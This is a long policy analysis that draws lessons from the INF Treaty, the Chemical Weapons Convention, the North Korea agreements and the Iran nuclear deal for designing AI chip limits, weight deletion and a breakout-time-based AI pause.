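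The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019, six months after warning that it would do so unless Russia returned to compliance. The treaty's notice period is also six months. In TRT World's *US pulls out of Soviet-era nuclear missile pact with Russia*, NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, contrasted the growing number of new Russian missiles in Europe with the absence of new American ones. If the American account is right, the United States had complied and was behind in new missiles when it became free to respond. The notice period didn't cause this gap, since the violation had begun years earlier.

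President Vladimir Putin then offered a moratorium under which Russia would not deploy such missiles in any region until American ones arrived there. The United States and its allies rejected the offer because they believed Russia had already deployed some of these missiles (Liang, 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). In October 2020 Putin suggested mutual inspections, in which NATO could check that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad and Russia could check American missile-defence launchers in Romania and Poland. The sides discussed limits again in the winter of 2021–22, but Washington withdrew from the talks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

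Russia ended its moratorium on 4 August 2025 with only a Foreign Ministry statement, which said that the conditions for restraint no longer existed (The Moscow Times, 2025). The ministry pointed to Typhon, an American launcher that the US Army had taken to the Philippines in 2024. Typhon can fire the Tomahawk cruise missile from the ground and uses a version of a launcher already common on warships. The INF Treaty had never restricted missiles at sea, so the United States could field the banned type of missile again by moving existing technology ashore. Three days before the moratorium ended, Putin had said that Russia was mass-producing the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range ballistic missile it had already fired at Ukraine.

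Russia still objects to American missile deployments in Europe. Its Foreign Ministry warned on 7 September that such deployments, particularly in Norway, would remove the basis for talks on strategic stability, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US Placing Missiles in Europe to Cancel Strategic Stability Talks Prerequisites*, 2026).

The destruction of 2,692 missiles was irreversible for those missiles, but it did not permanently prevent the two countries from building others. The United States had a ground-launched system abroad within about five years of leaving the INF Treaty, even though it was in no great hurry. The ban lasted far longer than that, which suggests that for most of that time the two governments' wish to keep it mattered more than the difficulty of rebuilding.

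### The timetable of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention had to work for any number of states with stocks of any size. Its verification annex, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, contains the timetable. It defines destruction as converting chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way" into a form unsuitable for weapons, and making munitions permanently unusable.

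Like the INF Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to provide information before they destroy weapons. A state declares the quantity of each chemical and the location of each store, and may then move weapons out of the stores only to destroy them. Inspectors count the stocks, seal them where necessary and monitor each store until it is empty. They are also present at the destruction plants while these operate.

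The annex then divides the weapons into three categories. Category 1 covers weapons based on the chemicals the convention treats as most dangerous, such as the nerve agent sarin. Category 2 covers weapons based on other chemicals, and Category 3 covers empty munitions and equipment.

| Years after the convention takes effect for a state | Category 1 | Categories 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | Destruction has begun, in equal annual amounts |
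| 2 | Destruction has begun and the first plant has passed its tests | |
| 3 | At least 1% destroyed | |
| 5 | At least 20% | 100% |
| 7 | At least 45% | |
| 10 | 100% | |

A state can therefore finish destroying its empty shells and less dangerous chemicals while it still holds four-fifths of its most dangerous weapons. The annex gives several reasons for this order, including "undiminished security" for members throughout the process and building confidence early on. Safety is another reason, because a country that has never run a destruction plant can gain experience before it has to process thousands of tonnes.

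The Category 1 instalments are 1%, 19%, 25% and 55%. The small start fits Watson's advice for dealing with an unknown partner. Under the instalment model, however, the final step should be small, and here it is the largest. A state that stopped after year 7 would keep more than half of its most dangerous weapons, while the others might destroy all of theirs. The process was still completed, probably less because of the schedule than because the main holders no longer valued the weapons much.

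### How percentages keep unequal holders in step

The annex calls the principle behind the order of destruction "levelling out". The timetable applies it by setting percentages, so the parties don't need to start with equal stocks. If two states had 40,000 and 30,000 tonnes of Category 1 weapons, roughly the sizes of the Russian and American stockpiles, and followed the timetable exactly, they would have 32,000 and 24,000 tonnes left after year 5, and 22,000 and 16,500 after year 7. The larger stock would stay a third bigger until both were gone, so neither state's relative position would worsen, and the gap would shrink from 10,000 tonnes to 5,500 after year 7 and then to nothing.

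This would fail if the states destroyed equal tonnages. If each destroyed 3,000 tonnes a year, the smaller holder would have none left after ten years, while the larger would still have 10,000 tonnes. Equal ceilings, as in the INF Treaty, have the opposite effect, because the larger holder gives up its lead early. A government with a lead is likely to prefer percentages, and one that is behind will prefer ceilings.

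A percentage schedule depends on an accurate initial declaration. If the state with 30,000 declared tonnes has hidden another 3,000, the secret stock is 9% of its actual holdings at the start, 15% by the end of year 7, and all that remains after year 10. Honest destruction by the other party makes the hidden weapons more valuable at each stage, so inspectors need to search hardest for undeclared stocks near the end, when the declared ones are almost gone and work at the known sites is running down.

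The annex also provides for delay. A state that expects to miss an intermediate target can ask for an extension at least 180 days before that target is due, but it must still meet the next target on time. To extend the final deadline, a state must apply by the end of year 9. The conference of all members decides and may grant no more than five extra years. During the extension, the state must report on its progress to the convention's executive council at least every 90 days.

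The United States and Russia both missed their deadlines and asked for more time, citing technical complications and environmental concerns, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy organisation. When the Center made its count, the United States had destroyed nearly 90% of its roughly 31,000 tons of chemical weapons, and Russia had destroyed 57% of its roughly 41,000 tons. The timetable was supposed to keep these percentages equal, but the United States continued destroying its stockpile even though Russia had more than five times as much left.

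Russia and the United States also missed the absolute limit of 15 years, which expired in April 2012. Russia finished destroying its declared weapons in 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, which completed the destruction of all the stockpiles that members had declared. Other members could tolerate an eleven-year overrun because inspectors were watching the remaining stocks and the delay gave neither country a new military advantage.

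### Applying a destruction schedule to AI chips

As with missiles, inspectors can count declared AI chips, check them against a list and watch a machine shred them. But a state that destroyed its chips would keep its algorithms and model weights, much as the superpowers kept their warheads and guidance systems. It could use the algorithms and weights again as soon as it had new hardware.

Chips also lose value much faster than missiles or nerve agents, because newer ones do the same work more cheaply. If a chip's value halves every two years, a state that destroys its chips exactly on the convention's Category 1 deadlines gives up less than 8% of the stock's original value, counting each batch at its worth on the day it is destroyed. The 55% of chips destroyed in year 10 are by then worth less than 2% of that original value. If the parties compressed the same schedule into one year, the state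 would give up about 75%. A long schedule that seems cautious would let each side use its chips for most of their working lives and then count their disposal as a concession. Negotiators could avoid this by setting targets as a share of each country's current computing power, measured again at every stage.

Such a measure would also have to cover new chips. If a country owns a million chips and destroys 200,000 a year, its stockpile still grows if it buys or makes 300,000. The INF Treaty dealt with the equivalent problem by stopping production on its first day, well before the deadline for destroying the missiles already in service. A similar halt would be much harder for chips, because the factories that make them also supply phones, cars and ordinary servers. Monitoring even one plant, Votkinsk, where one missile resembled a banned type, took a permanent team for years.

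Owners also have less incentive to destroy AI chips than chemical weapons. Old chemical weapons are expensive to guard and dangerous to store, so a government gains something by getting rid of them. AI chips earn money every day they run, which gives their owners a reason to cite technical difficulties and delay. A state that missed a deadline by six months could use that time to train a new model on the chips it was supposed to have destroyed, so the other parties could not be as patient as the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention were. They would need a way to keep overdue chips switched off until they could be destroyed.

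## North Korea's nuclear freeze and "action for action"

The United States and North Korea twice attempted a staged exchange, first under the Agreed Framework of 1994 and then in the Six-Party Talks of 2003 to 2008. North Korea was to shut down and later dismantle its plutonium plants, while the United States and its allies provided fuel and power stations and improved relations. Unlike the two sides of the INF Treaty, which gave up the same kind of weapon, these governments had nothing similar to exchange. Both attempts broke down before North Korea dismantled the plants, and it now has nuclear weapons.

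### The order of steps in 1994

North Korea joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in 1985, promising not to build nuclear weapons. In 1992 it opened its sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance with the treaty. It reportedly declared about 90 grams of plutonium from a single round of *reprocessing*, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel, but the inspectors concluded that there had been several rounds. North Korea refused the inspections that might have settled the matter, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended its withdrawal in June, and in October 1994 it concluded the Agreed Framework with the United States.

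According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the one working reactor at the Yongbyon nuclear centre could produce about 7 kilograms of plutonium a year. Two larger reactors under construction would have added 200 kilograms a year, enough for about 50 bombs. An American-led consortium called KEDO would replace them with two light-water reactors, which are less convenient for making bomb material. A White House fact sheet in USIA's *KEDO, DPRK Conclude Supply Agreement for LWR Project* (1995) describes how the steps depended on one another.

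| Stage | United States and KEDO | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| From late 1994 | Ship heavy fuel oil, up to 500,000 tons a year, until the first new reactor is finished | Freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring |
| Reactor contract (December 1995) | Begin the project, aiming to finish in 2003 | Readmit inspectors to sites outside the freeze |
| "Significant portion" of the project complete | Finish the buildings for the first reactor | Account fully for its past plutonium and accept the inspections this requires |
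| Key nuclear components | Begin delivering them | Send its used fuel abroad |
| First reactor complete | Hand it over and stop the oil | Begin dismantling the old plants |
| Second reactor complete | Hand it over | Finish dismantling |

Either side could undo its early steps quickly. The oil came by ship, so KEDO only had to stop sending it. North Korea kept the frozen plants in working order and, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), briefly ran the mixing equipment in its reprocessing plant each month so that it would still work if the agreement collapsed. The used fuel stayed at Yongbyon with its plutonium inside, which kept North Korea's breakout time short.

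The two unfinished reactors were an exception. They deteriorated while construction was halted, and North Korea never completed them. It therefore lost almost all of its planned plutonium production through a freeze that looked fully reversible.

The light-water reactors were slow to build and useless until the nuclear components arrived. American officials saw this as protection, because if North Korea refused inspections, it would be left with the "empty shells" of two reactors. According to GAO, North Korea regarded the delay in inspections as leverage to make the United States follow through. Each side withheld what the other wanted most until the middle of the sequence, which they never reached.

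The United States also avoided a legal commitment. State Department officials told GAO they chose a nonbinding agreement to stay flexible in responding to North Korea's conduct. In his *Letter of Assurances in Connection with the Agreed Framework* (1994), President Clinton promised to use the full powers of his office to arrange the reactors and the oil. But Congress had to approve about $30 million a year for the oil and KEDO's running costs, and most of its members were sceptical of the deal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*.

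### Two accounts of the collapse

KEDO poured the concrete foundation of the first reactor only in August 2002, the Arms Control Association reported, so it could not finish the reactor in 2003. That October the American envoy James Kelly told officials in Pyongyang that the United States had evidence of a secret programme to enrich uranium, another way to make material for a bomb. The State Department's *North Korea Nuclear Program Violates Treaty Commitments* (2002) gives the American account. North Korea's foreign ministry gave its own in two statements, which the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reproduced in *North Korea Nuclear Crisis* and *Time to Decide Who Is to Blame for the Collapse* (2002).

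| In dispute | The American side | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | North Korea had pursued it for several years, and its officials acknowledged this to Kelly | Kelly produced no evidence |
| Reactors | KEDO's board later blamed North Korea for failing to take the steps on which construction depended | After eight years the Americans had only prepared the site |
| Relations | Washington had been ready to offer economic and political benefits if North Korea changed its conduct | Washington kept its sanctions, spoke of an "axis of evil" and made North Korea a target for nuclear attack |
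| Inspections | North Korea was violating the NPT and its agreement with the IAEA | A confidential minute postponed inspections until the turbines and generators had arrived |
| Oil | KEDO stopped it because of the enrichment programme | Stopping it broke the last promise the United States was keeping |

North Korea has repeatedly denied making the admission, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*. In its October statement, the ministry said North Korea had told Kelly it was *entitled* to nuclear weapons, which is a different claim. The ministry was less consistent about the oil. In October it said the United States had observed none of the agreement's four articles, but in November it complained that the Americans had stopped observing the article on oil.

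The American account doesn't explain most of the construction delay, since the reactors were already years late before Kelly's visit. Later events partly support its claim about enrichment. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant at Yongbyon, although this doesn't establish how far the programme had advanced in 2002.

Both sides then undid their first steps within about three months. On 14 November, KEDO (2002) announced that it would suspend oil deliveries from December. A tanker carrying 47,000 tons had already slowed to await the decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Agree With U.S., Suspend Oil for N. Korea* (2002), and KEDO let it deliver this last cargo. North Korea ordered the inspectors out on 27 December, and they left four days later, as the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear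 Facilities* records. The reactor was running again from February 2003, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Today Marks 20 Years Since North Korea's NPT Withdrawal* (2023).

The used fuel was a more urgent danger than the reactor. Experts cited by the Mail & Guardian thought North Korea could reprocess it to make several more bombs within six months. KEDO halted construction of the light-water reactors in December 2003 and cancelled them in May 2006.

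### Leaving the NPT without a new notice

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT with immediate effect. The NPT requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had already given this in 1993. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, the country had suspended its first withdrawal on the last day of the notice period and now claimed it could resume where it had stopped.

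In *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, the law professor Kirgis (2003) argued that North Korea had failed to meet the notice requirement but that its withdrawal might still be valid, because the treaty words the notice as a promise rather than a condition of leaving. States that could show harm from the missing notice could in theory claim reparation. North Korea's inspection agreement with the IAEA lasted only as long as its membership of the NPT, so a valid withdrawal would also end that agreement.

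Even a full notice period would have given the other parties little protection, because the inspectors had already left and the reactor restarted within weeks. A new treaty could close these gaps by stating that a suspended notice lapses and that inspections continue for some time after a party leaves.

### "Action for action" and the disabling of Yongbyon

North Korea, the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea took part in the Six-Party Talks. In September 2005 North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons and programmes, and the others promised energy aid and moves towards normal relations. The State Department's *Joint Statement of the Fourth Round of the Six-Party Talks* (2005) commits the parties to proceed in phases on the principle of "commitment for commitment, action for action".

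Arms Control Wonk noted at the time that the statement didn't define "action for action." The timing of dismantlement and rewards and the method of verification were also undecided, according to the United States Institute of Peace study *Dismantling the DPRK's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2006). The parties were required to take turns, but they hadn't agreed which action would earn which reward. A day after the statement, North Korea said it expected a light-water reactor before it dismantled anything.

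North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006, and the six governments agreed on a timetable in February 2007. North Korea had 60 days to shut down and seal Yongbyon in return for 50,000 tons of heavy fuel oil. It would receive another 950,000 tons, or aid of the same value, for declaring all its nuclear programmes and disabling its plants. North Korea would thus get only 5% of the oil for the shutdown. The shutdown came three months late, in July, because North Korea first insisted on recovering about $25 million frozen in a bank in Macau.

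*Disablement* was a compromise between a shutdown, which North Korea could reverse by breaking seals, and dismantlement, which it was not ready to accept. From November 2007, crews removed or cut equipment at the reactor, the reprocessing plant and the fuel factory while American experts watched. American officials wanted steps that would take about a year to reverse. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory who toured the site, estimated that reversing them would take six to twelve months. North Korea kept many of the removed parts in storage nearby.

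The crews also had to unload about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor. North Korea slowed this work from about 80 rods a day to about 15, complaining that the promised aid was late. Because unloading took thousands of small actions, North Korea could match its pace to the aid deliveries without breaking off the deal. Unloading the rods made the reactor harder to restart, but it also made a new batch of plutonium available for reprocessing, which made it easier to build bombs quickly.

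On 27 June 2008, a day after handing over its nuclear declaration, North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras. The United States had announced that it would take North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism, but held back because the parties had not agreed on how to verify the declaration. North Korea stopped disabling its nuclear facilities in August and had the IAEA remove its seals from the reprocessing plant in September. An American envoy then returned from Pyongyang with what he understood to be an oral agreement on verification. Washington took North Korea off the list on 11 October, and North Korea resumed the disablement.

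The agreement failed when the parties tried to put it in writing. In December North Korea refused a protocol that would have let inspectors take samples away for analysis, and the six governments have not met as a group since. In April 2009, after the UN Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, North Korea expelled the inspectors again. Less than two weeks later it said it was reprocessing the fuel rods, and in May it tested a second bomb.

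The reactor itself didn't restart until August 2013, although technical estimates had allowed for a much earlier restart. North Korea cooled it with river water instead of rebuilding the cooling tower. By then it also had another way to make bomb material, an enrichment plant in a building of the disabled fuel factory, which it had shown the Americans in 2010. The United States could also reverse its concession, and it put North Korea back on the terrorism list in 2017.

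### Late inspections or slow rewards

One explanation for both failures is that verification came too late. In 1994 American officials expected the full inspection to begin in about 1999. By 2000 the estimate was 2004, according to the nuclear analyst David Albright, who warned that the lack of openness could threaten the whole agreement (*Presentations by David Albright*, 2000).

The evidence was also disappearing. In May 1994 North Korea had unloaded its reactor without setting aside the rods that inspectors wanted to measure, and the IAEA called the result irreversible. The short-lived isotopes that would have helped reconstruct the reactor's history decayed year by year. North Korea also refused to let the IAEA install instruments on its tanks of liquid nuclear waste, another record of past reprocessing. GAO found that the Agreed Framework contained nothing specific about preserving such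 evidence.

American negotiators replied that North Korea would not move on this point and that the alternative was no freeze at all. Even without planning to cheat, North Korea had a reason to resist, because a full inspection would have revealed how much plutonium it had, and it could not have taken that information back if the reactors never came.

The rival explanation is that the rewards were too slow and too easy to withdraw. *Critical Analysis of the 1994 Agreed Framework* (2002) describes oil shipments that were habitually late, reactors still many years from completion and no progress on economic and political normalisation. KEDO's board stopped the oil in a single meeting. North Korea then said it might reverse its withdrawal from the NPT if the oil resumed, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNET Week in Review 10 January, 2003* (2003). In 2008 North Korea slowed or stopped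 the disablement when the United States delayed its promised steps, and resumed it when the United States delivered them.

Slow rewards explain the interruptions of 2008 well, but the crisis of 2002 less well. If Kelly was right that the enrichment programme was several years old, North Korea had started it while the oil was still arriving. North Korea may have wanted insurance in case the reactors were never built, or it may have meant to cheat from the start. Faster deliveries would not have helped Washington work out which explanation was correct.

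The Agreed Framework also made each problem worse by tying inspections to the construction of the reactors. Every construction delay postponed the inspections, and each year without them gave sceptics in Congress another reason to withhold money. Negotiators could have set a calendar date for the inspections and promised to compensate North Korea if the reactors were late.

For AI, the equivalent evidence would be the records of past training runs, which companies can overwrite long before governments agree on who may read them. The first stage of an agreement could require each side to keep these records under seal in its own territory. This would cost little, reveal almost nothing, and preserve the evidence for later inspection.

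## The Iran nuclear deal and a proposed AI pause based on breakout time

North Korea's full inspection was to come years after its first rewards, and it never took place. Under the Iran nuclear deal of 2015, officially the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, an inspectors' report triggered the main reward. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China agreed to lift sanctions. American officials judged the limits by breakout time, which they defined as the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. An essay published online in September 2026 proposes designing a pause in AI development around the same measure.

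### Sanctions relief on the day of certification

Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, which spin fast to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power station fuel is less than 5% uranium-235, and bomb material is about 90%. Before the deal, Iran had more than 19,000 centrifuges, several tonnes of enriched uranium, and an unfinished reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium. *Annex V*, published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, gives the order in which the parties had to act.

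| Date | Iran | The other parties |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption Day, October 2015 | Starts preparing its nuclear steps | The United States issues waivers and the EU adopts a regulation, both to take effect on Implementation Day |
| Implementation Day, 16 January 2016 | Has completed its main nuclear steps, as the IAEA confirms | UN, EU and American sanctions relief takes effect |
| One year later | Has cleared the remaining surplus equipment from its Fordow plant | |
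| Transition Day, October 2023 at the latest | Seeks its parliament's approval of stricter inspections | The EU lifts further sanctions, and the US administration asks Congress to end its own by law |
| Termination Day, October 2025 | | The UN resolution behind the deal expires, unless the old sanctions have returned |

The United States and the EU thus had to sign the sanctions relief months before Iran finished its part, and by Implementation Day only the IAEA's report was still needed. The IAEA certified Iran's work on 16 January 2016, and the relief began the same day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2016).

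Iran had by then cut its installed centrifuges to 6,104. Of these, 5,060 at Natanz could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, and 1,044 at Fordow could not enrich uranium at all. The Iran Primer's *Progress on Enacting Nuclear Deal* records that Iran shipped more than 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) of low-enriched uranium to Russia on 28 December 2015. It could keep only 300 kilograms. At Arak, workers removed the calandria, the reactor's core vessel, and filled its openings with concrete. Iran was exposed only briefly, since the relief came 19 days after the uranium left. The deal also entitled Iran to natural uranium in exchange for what it shipped.

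These steps differed widely in how hard they were to undo. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) lists what inspectors checked at each site. Iran had put most of the removed centrifuges into a continuously monitored hall at Natanz, where it could get them back by expelling the inspectors. It made one line of test centrifuges harder to restore by taking out the rotors and injecting epoxy resin into the pipes. The US president had only waived the sanctions laws, which were to stay on the books until at least Transition Day.

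Iran also met the deadline that fell after it had received sanctions relief. Amano (2017), in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran Concerning Centrifuge Removal*, confirmed that inspectors had verified the removal of centrifuges from Fordow on 15 January 2017, a day before it was due.

### What a year of breakout time measured

According to the White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon*, the deal lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least twelve months. The uranium shipment alone accounted for much of the increase. On the day of the shipment, Secretary of State John Kerry said it had more than tripled the earlier breakout time.

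Breakout time depends on how much enrichment work remains and how fast the centrifuges can do it. Natural uranium has about 7 atoms of uranium-235 in every 1,000. If none of those 7 are lost, centrifuges have to remove about 809 other atoms to reach 3.67%, and a total of about 988 to reach 60%. Removing only about 4 more makes the material weapons grade. This is why the deal limited both the stockpile and the number of machines, and why even a fairly small stock at 60% is dangerous.

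The deal does not specify a minimum breakout time of one year. Officials chose that figure to leave enough time for what the former White House official Jon Wolfsthal called "an international response" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*, 2024). Another official admitted that a single number also helped win political support for the deal.

The estimate assumed that Iran would use the plants it had declared, although American intelligence thought a secret plant more likely. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, noted that the IAEA had not determined how many centrifuges Iran had ever made. Inspectors could count and number the parts Iran showed them, but this didn't prove that Iran had shown them everything. Eric Brewer, a former intelligence official, was less worried. He argued that monitoring would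 almost certainly expose a dash for a bomb at the known sites, which made an attempt unlikely even if breakout time was less than a year.

### How snapback worked

The sanctions that hurt Iran included several UN Security Council resolutions. The Council suspended their effect but kept a way to restore them, set out in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* and the attached text of the deal:

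1. A participant that believes another has broken the deal complains to a joint commission of all participants, which has 15 days to settle the matter.
2. Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both have another 15 days. The commission then has up to 5 days to consider the board's opinion.
3. If the complaining state is still dissatisfied and considers the violation significant, it can notify the Security Council.
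4. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution to *continue* the sanctions relief. If no member proposes one within 10 days, the Council's president must do so.
5. If the Council has not adopted that resolution when the 30 days are up, the old sanctions apply again from midnight.

The whole process takes at most 65 days unless the participants agree to extend the first stages.

The fourth step got around the veto. Any of the Council's five permanent members can block a resolution, so Russia or China could normally have protected Iran from new sanctions. But under snapback the vote was on keeping the relief, and if that resolution failed for any reason, the sanctions returned. A Russian veto would therefore have helped restore them, and Britain or the United States could bring them back by vetoing the resolution, even if every other member supported it. The Council could still "decide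 otherwise", but this would have taken another resolution, which any permanent member could also veto.

Snapback had two serious weaknesses. Iran had announced that it would treat the return of sanctions as a reason to stop complying, so any state that used the clause risked ending whatever restraint Iran still showed. The clause was also useless to Iran, whose only real remedy if another party broke its promises was to reduce its own compliance.

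### How each side took back its concessions

President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal. It had no withdrawal clause or notice period, and he could end the sanctions waivers without asking Congress. The American sanctions were fully back in force by November.

Iran waited for more than a year before it openly exceeded the limits. In July 2019 the IAEA began verifying breaches of the deal's limits on how much uranium Iran could hold, how far it could enrich it, and how many centrifuges it could install and where. In February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), an American official estimated in March 2022 that Iran's breakout time was as little as one week.

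Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025. Think Tank Weekly, a digest of policy papers, reports that Britain, France and Germany then triggered snapback in August and that UN sanctions returned in September. The three governments had little time left to act, because the snapback clause would have lapsed on Termination Day in October. But Iran had already abandoned most of the deal's limits, so the threat of renewed sanctions could preserve few of them.

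| Concession | How it was reversed |
|---|---|
| American sanctions relief | By presidential decision, within six months |
| UN sanctions relief | By snapback, 30 days after the Europeans notified the Council |
| Fewer centrifuges and less uranium | In stages from July 2019. Breakout time fell from a year to about a week in under three years |
| Extra monitoring | Iran stopped it in February 2021. Inspectors can return, but they cannot observe what they missed |
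| Concrete in the Arak reactor vessel | Apparently never reversed |

The United States could therefore reverse its commitments much faster than Iran could. Iran's slower reversal still left its nuclear program well beyond where it started, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. American officials told the Congressional Research Service that if Iran had returned to the agreed limits, its breakout time would have increased but stayed below a year. Iran could have put the same machines back into storage, but its engineers would still have known how to use them better. A promise to return to the original limits after a breach therefore doesn't restore all the safety those limits once provided.

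Bombing didn't remove this knowledge either. After the 2025 strikes, Trump declared that Iran's enrichment plants were "completely and totally obliterated" (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs*, 2026), but the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026) reports that before the 2025 war, American agencies estimated Iran would need nine months to build a complete weapon, and that afterwards they estimated a year. The fighting in 2026, which mostly hit conventional forces, didn't change that estimate.

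The inspectors now know much less than they did under the deal. Iran's last verified stock included 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, considers enough for about ten bombs. Satellite pictures showed regular traffic outside the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had kept enriched uranium, but inspectors could not go in, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). Inspectors still could not locate the material as of a report of 13 November, covered in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

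In a memorandum with the United States in June 2026, Iran repeated that it would not acquire nuclear weapons, but the two governments have not agreed on new limits. Grossi has suggested a gradual return of inspectors. Iran's nuclear chief replied on 29 November that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks, as The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports. Iran also refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad, which did much to lengthen its breakout time in 2015, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Iran has an obvious reason to refuse, because it sent its uranium abroad once and lost the sanctions relief within three years.

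### A pause that keeps everyone two to three years from danger

The September 2026 essay, published shortly before Trump and Xi met in Washington, argues that the parties to an AI pause should first define which systems would be dangerous. These would include AI that can continue its own development without people and AI that can help someone stage a biological attack. The parties would then restrict models and chips until a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to build a dangerous system from permitted technology.

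The author believes that fully automated AI development is one to two years away at the present pace. A freeze at today's level would therefore miss the target, so the author favours deleting the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. The parties would also cap the number of chips anyone may hold. Limits on models and chips can partly substitute for each other, as the limits on uranium and centrifuges did in the Iran deal. A pause that permits a stronger model might be as safe as one that permits a weaker model and twice as many chips.

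The authority running the pause would adjust the limits in response to events. For example, it could order companies to delete the strongest model still permitted if someone leaked a more efficient training method, or lower the cap on chips if someone published the weights of a model above the limit.

The essay attributes the collapse of the Iran deal to politics rather than to its breakout target. This is fair with respect to the technical limits, which Iran largely kept to for more than a year after the United States left the deal. But a breakout target only helps governments willing to use the time it gives them. The other parties could see Iran's breakout time shrinking for almost three years and found no peaceful way to stop it.

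### How far away danger is

Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, but they have no comparable way to measure AI progress. That progress also speeds itself up, because existing models help engineers build the next ones. The author accepts both difficulties and treats the long target as a safety margin. If the actual breakout time turned out to be a third of the target, a three-year target would still leave a tolerable one year, while a one-year target would leave only four months, which would be too short.

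A calculation shows where this margin is most useful. Suppose developers have taken 12 months to get from 60% to 80% of the way to a dangerous system, in four steps of five percentage points, and each step takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took.

| Time each step takes, compared with the last | From 80% to danger | From 50% to danger |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 months | 30 months |
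| 90% | 8 months | 28 months |
| 80% | 5 months | 28 months |
| 70% | 3 months | 31 months |

Near the dangerous level of capability, the estimate of breakout time depends almost entirely on how strongly AI speeds up its own development, which nobody can measure well in advance. Starting from 50%, the estimate is about two and a half years under all the assumptions, because most of the progress from that point has already happened and been recorded. This supports the essay's preference for a limit well below the capabilities of the best existing models.

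However, a developer starting again from 50% would repeat work that engineers already understand. If they could repeat it in a third of the original time, the figure in the third row would be 13 months rather than 28. Iran's knowledge of centrifuges shortened its breakout time in the same way, and AI engineers could remember even more of what they need. A government that deletes its best models to gain two years may therefore gain much less time.

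### Deleting the weights

Deleting a model delays its developer longer if the developer has fewer chips left. If the original run took three months on 100,000 chips, a company that still has all of them could replace the model in about three months, provided it kept its data and code. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take about 30 months. A treaty that required deletion without limiting chips would therefore cause little delay. Shipping out Iran's uranium was more effective because the deal also removed most of the centrifuges that Iran could have used to replace it.

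The other problem is that inspectors could not rule out hidden copies of a model. The IAEA could see concrete in a reactor vessel, and Iran had only one such vessel at Arak. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could watch a company erase every copy it declares and check those copies against its records of past transfers, but they could still miss an undeclared copy in a safe or one that a foreign intelligence service stole before the treaty. The inspectors who numbered Iran's centrifuge parts likewise did not know how many Iran had made, but making a new centrifuge requires a factory, whereas copying a file takes minutes.

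Chip monitoring would reduce the value of a hidden copy of a model, since its owner would still need hardware to run it. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and the hidden model could help engineers build its successor. Deletion therefore fits better at a late stage, after the parties have learned to find undeclared chips.

Before that, they could put the weights into sealed storage, as Iran did with its centrifuges. Each company could encrypt its model and erase the unencrypted copies, and the two governments could each hold half of the key. Secret copies would still be a problem. But an honest party would lose less if the deal failed, because the governments could unlock the models together and return to their starting positions. The parties would have to agree in advance when each must hand over its half of the key, or one government could keep the other's models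 locked indefinitely.

### The floor set by open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, and no treaty can recall them. The essay puts these models six to eight months behind the best closed ones, so even if every closed model disappeared, anyone could restart from the open ones. By the essay's figures, deletion would add at most those six to eight months to the one to two years remaining, giving 18 to 32 months. That range starts below the two-year minimum and ends below three years, so limits on chips would have to provide the remaining time.

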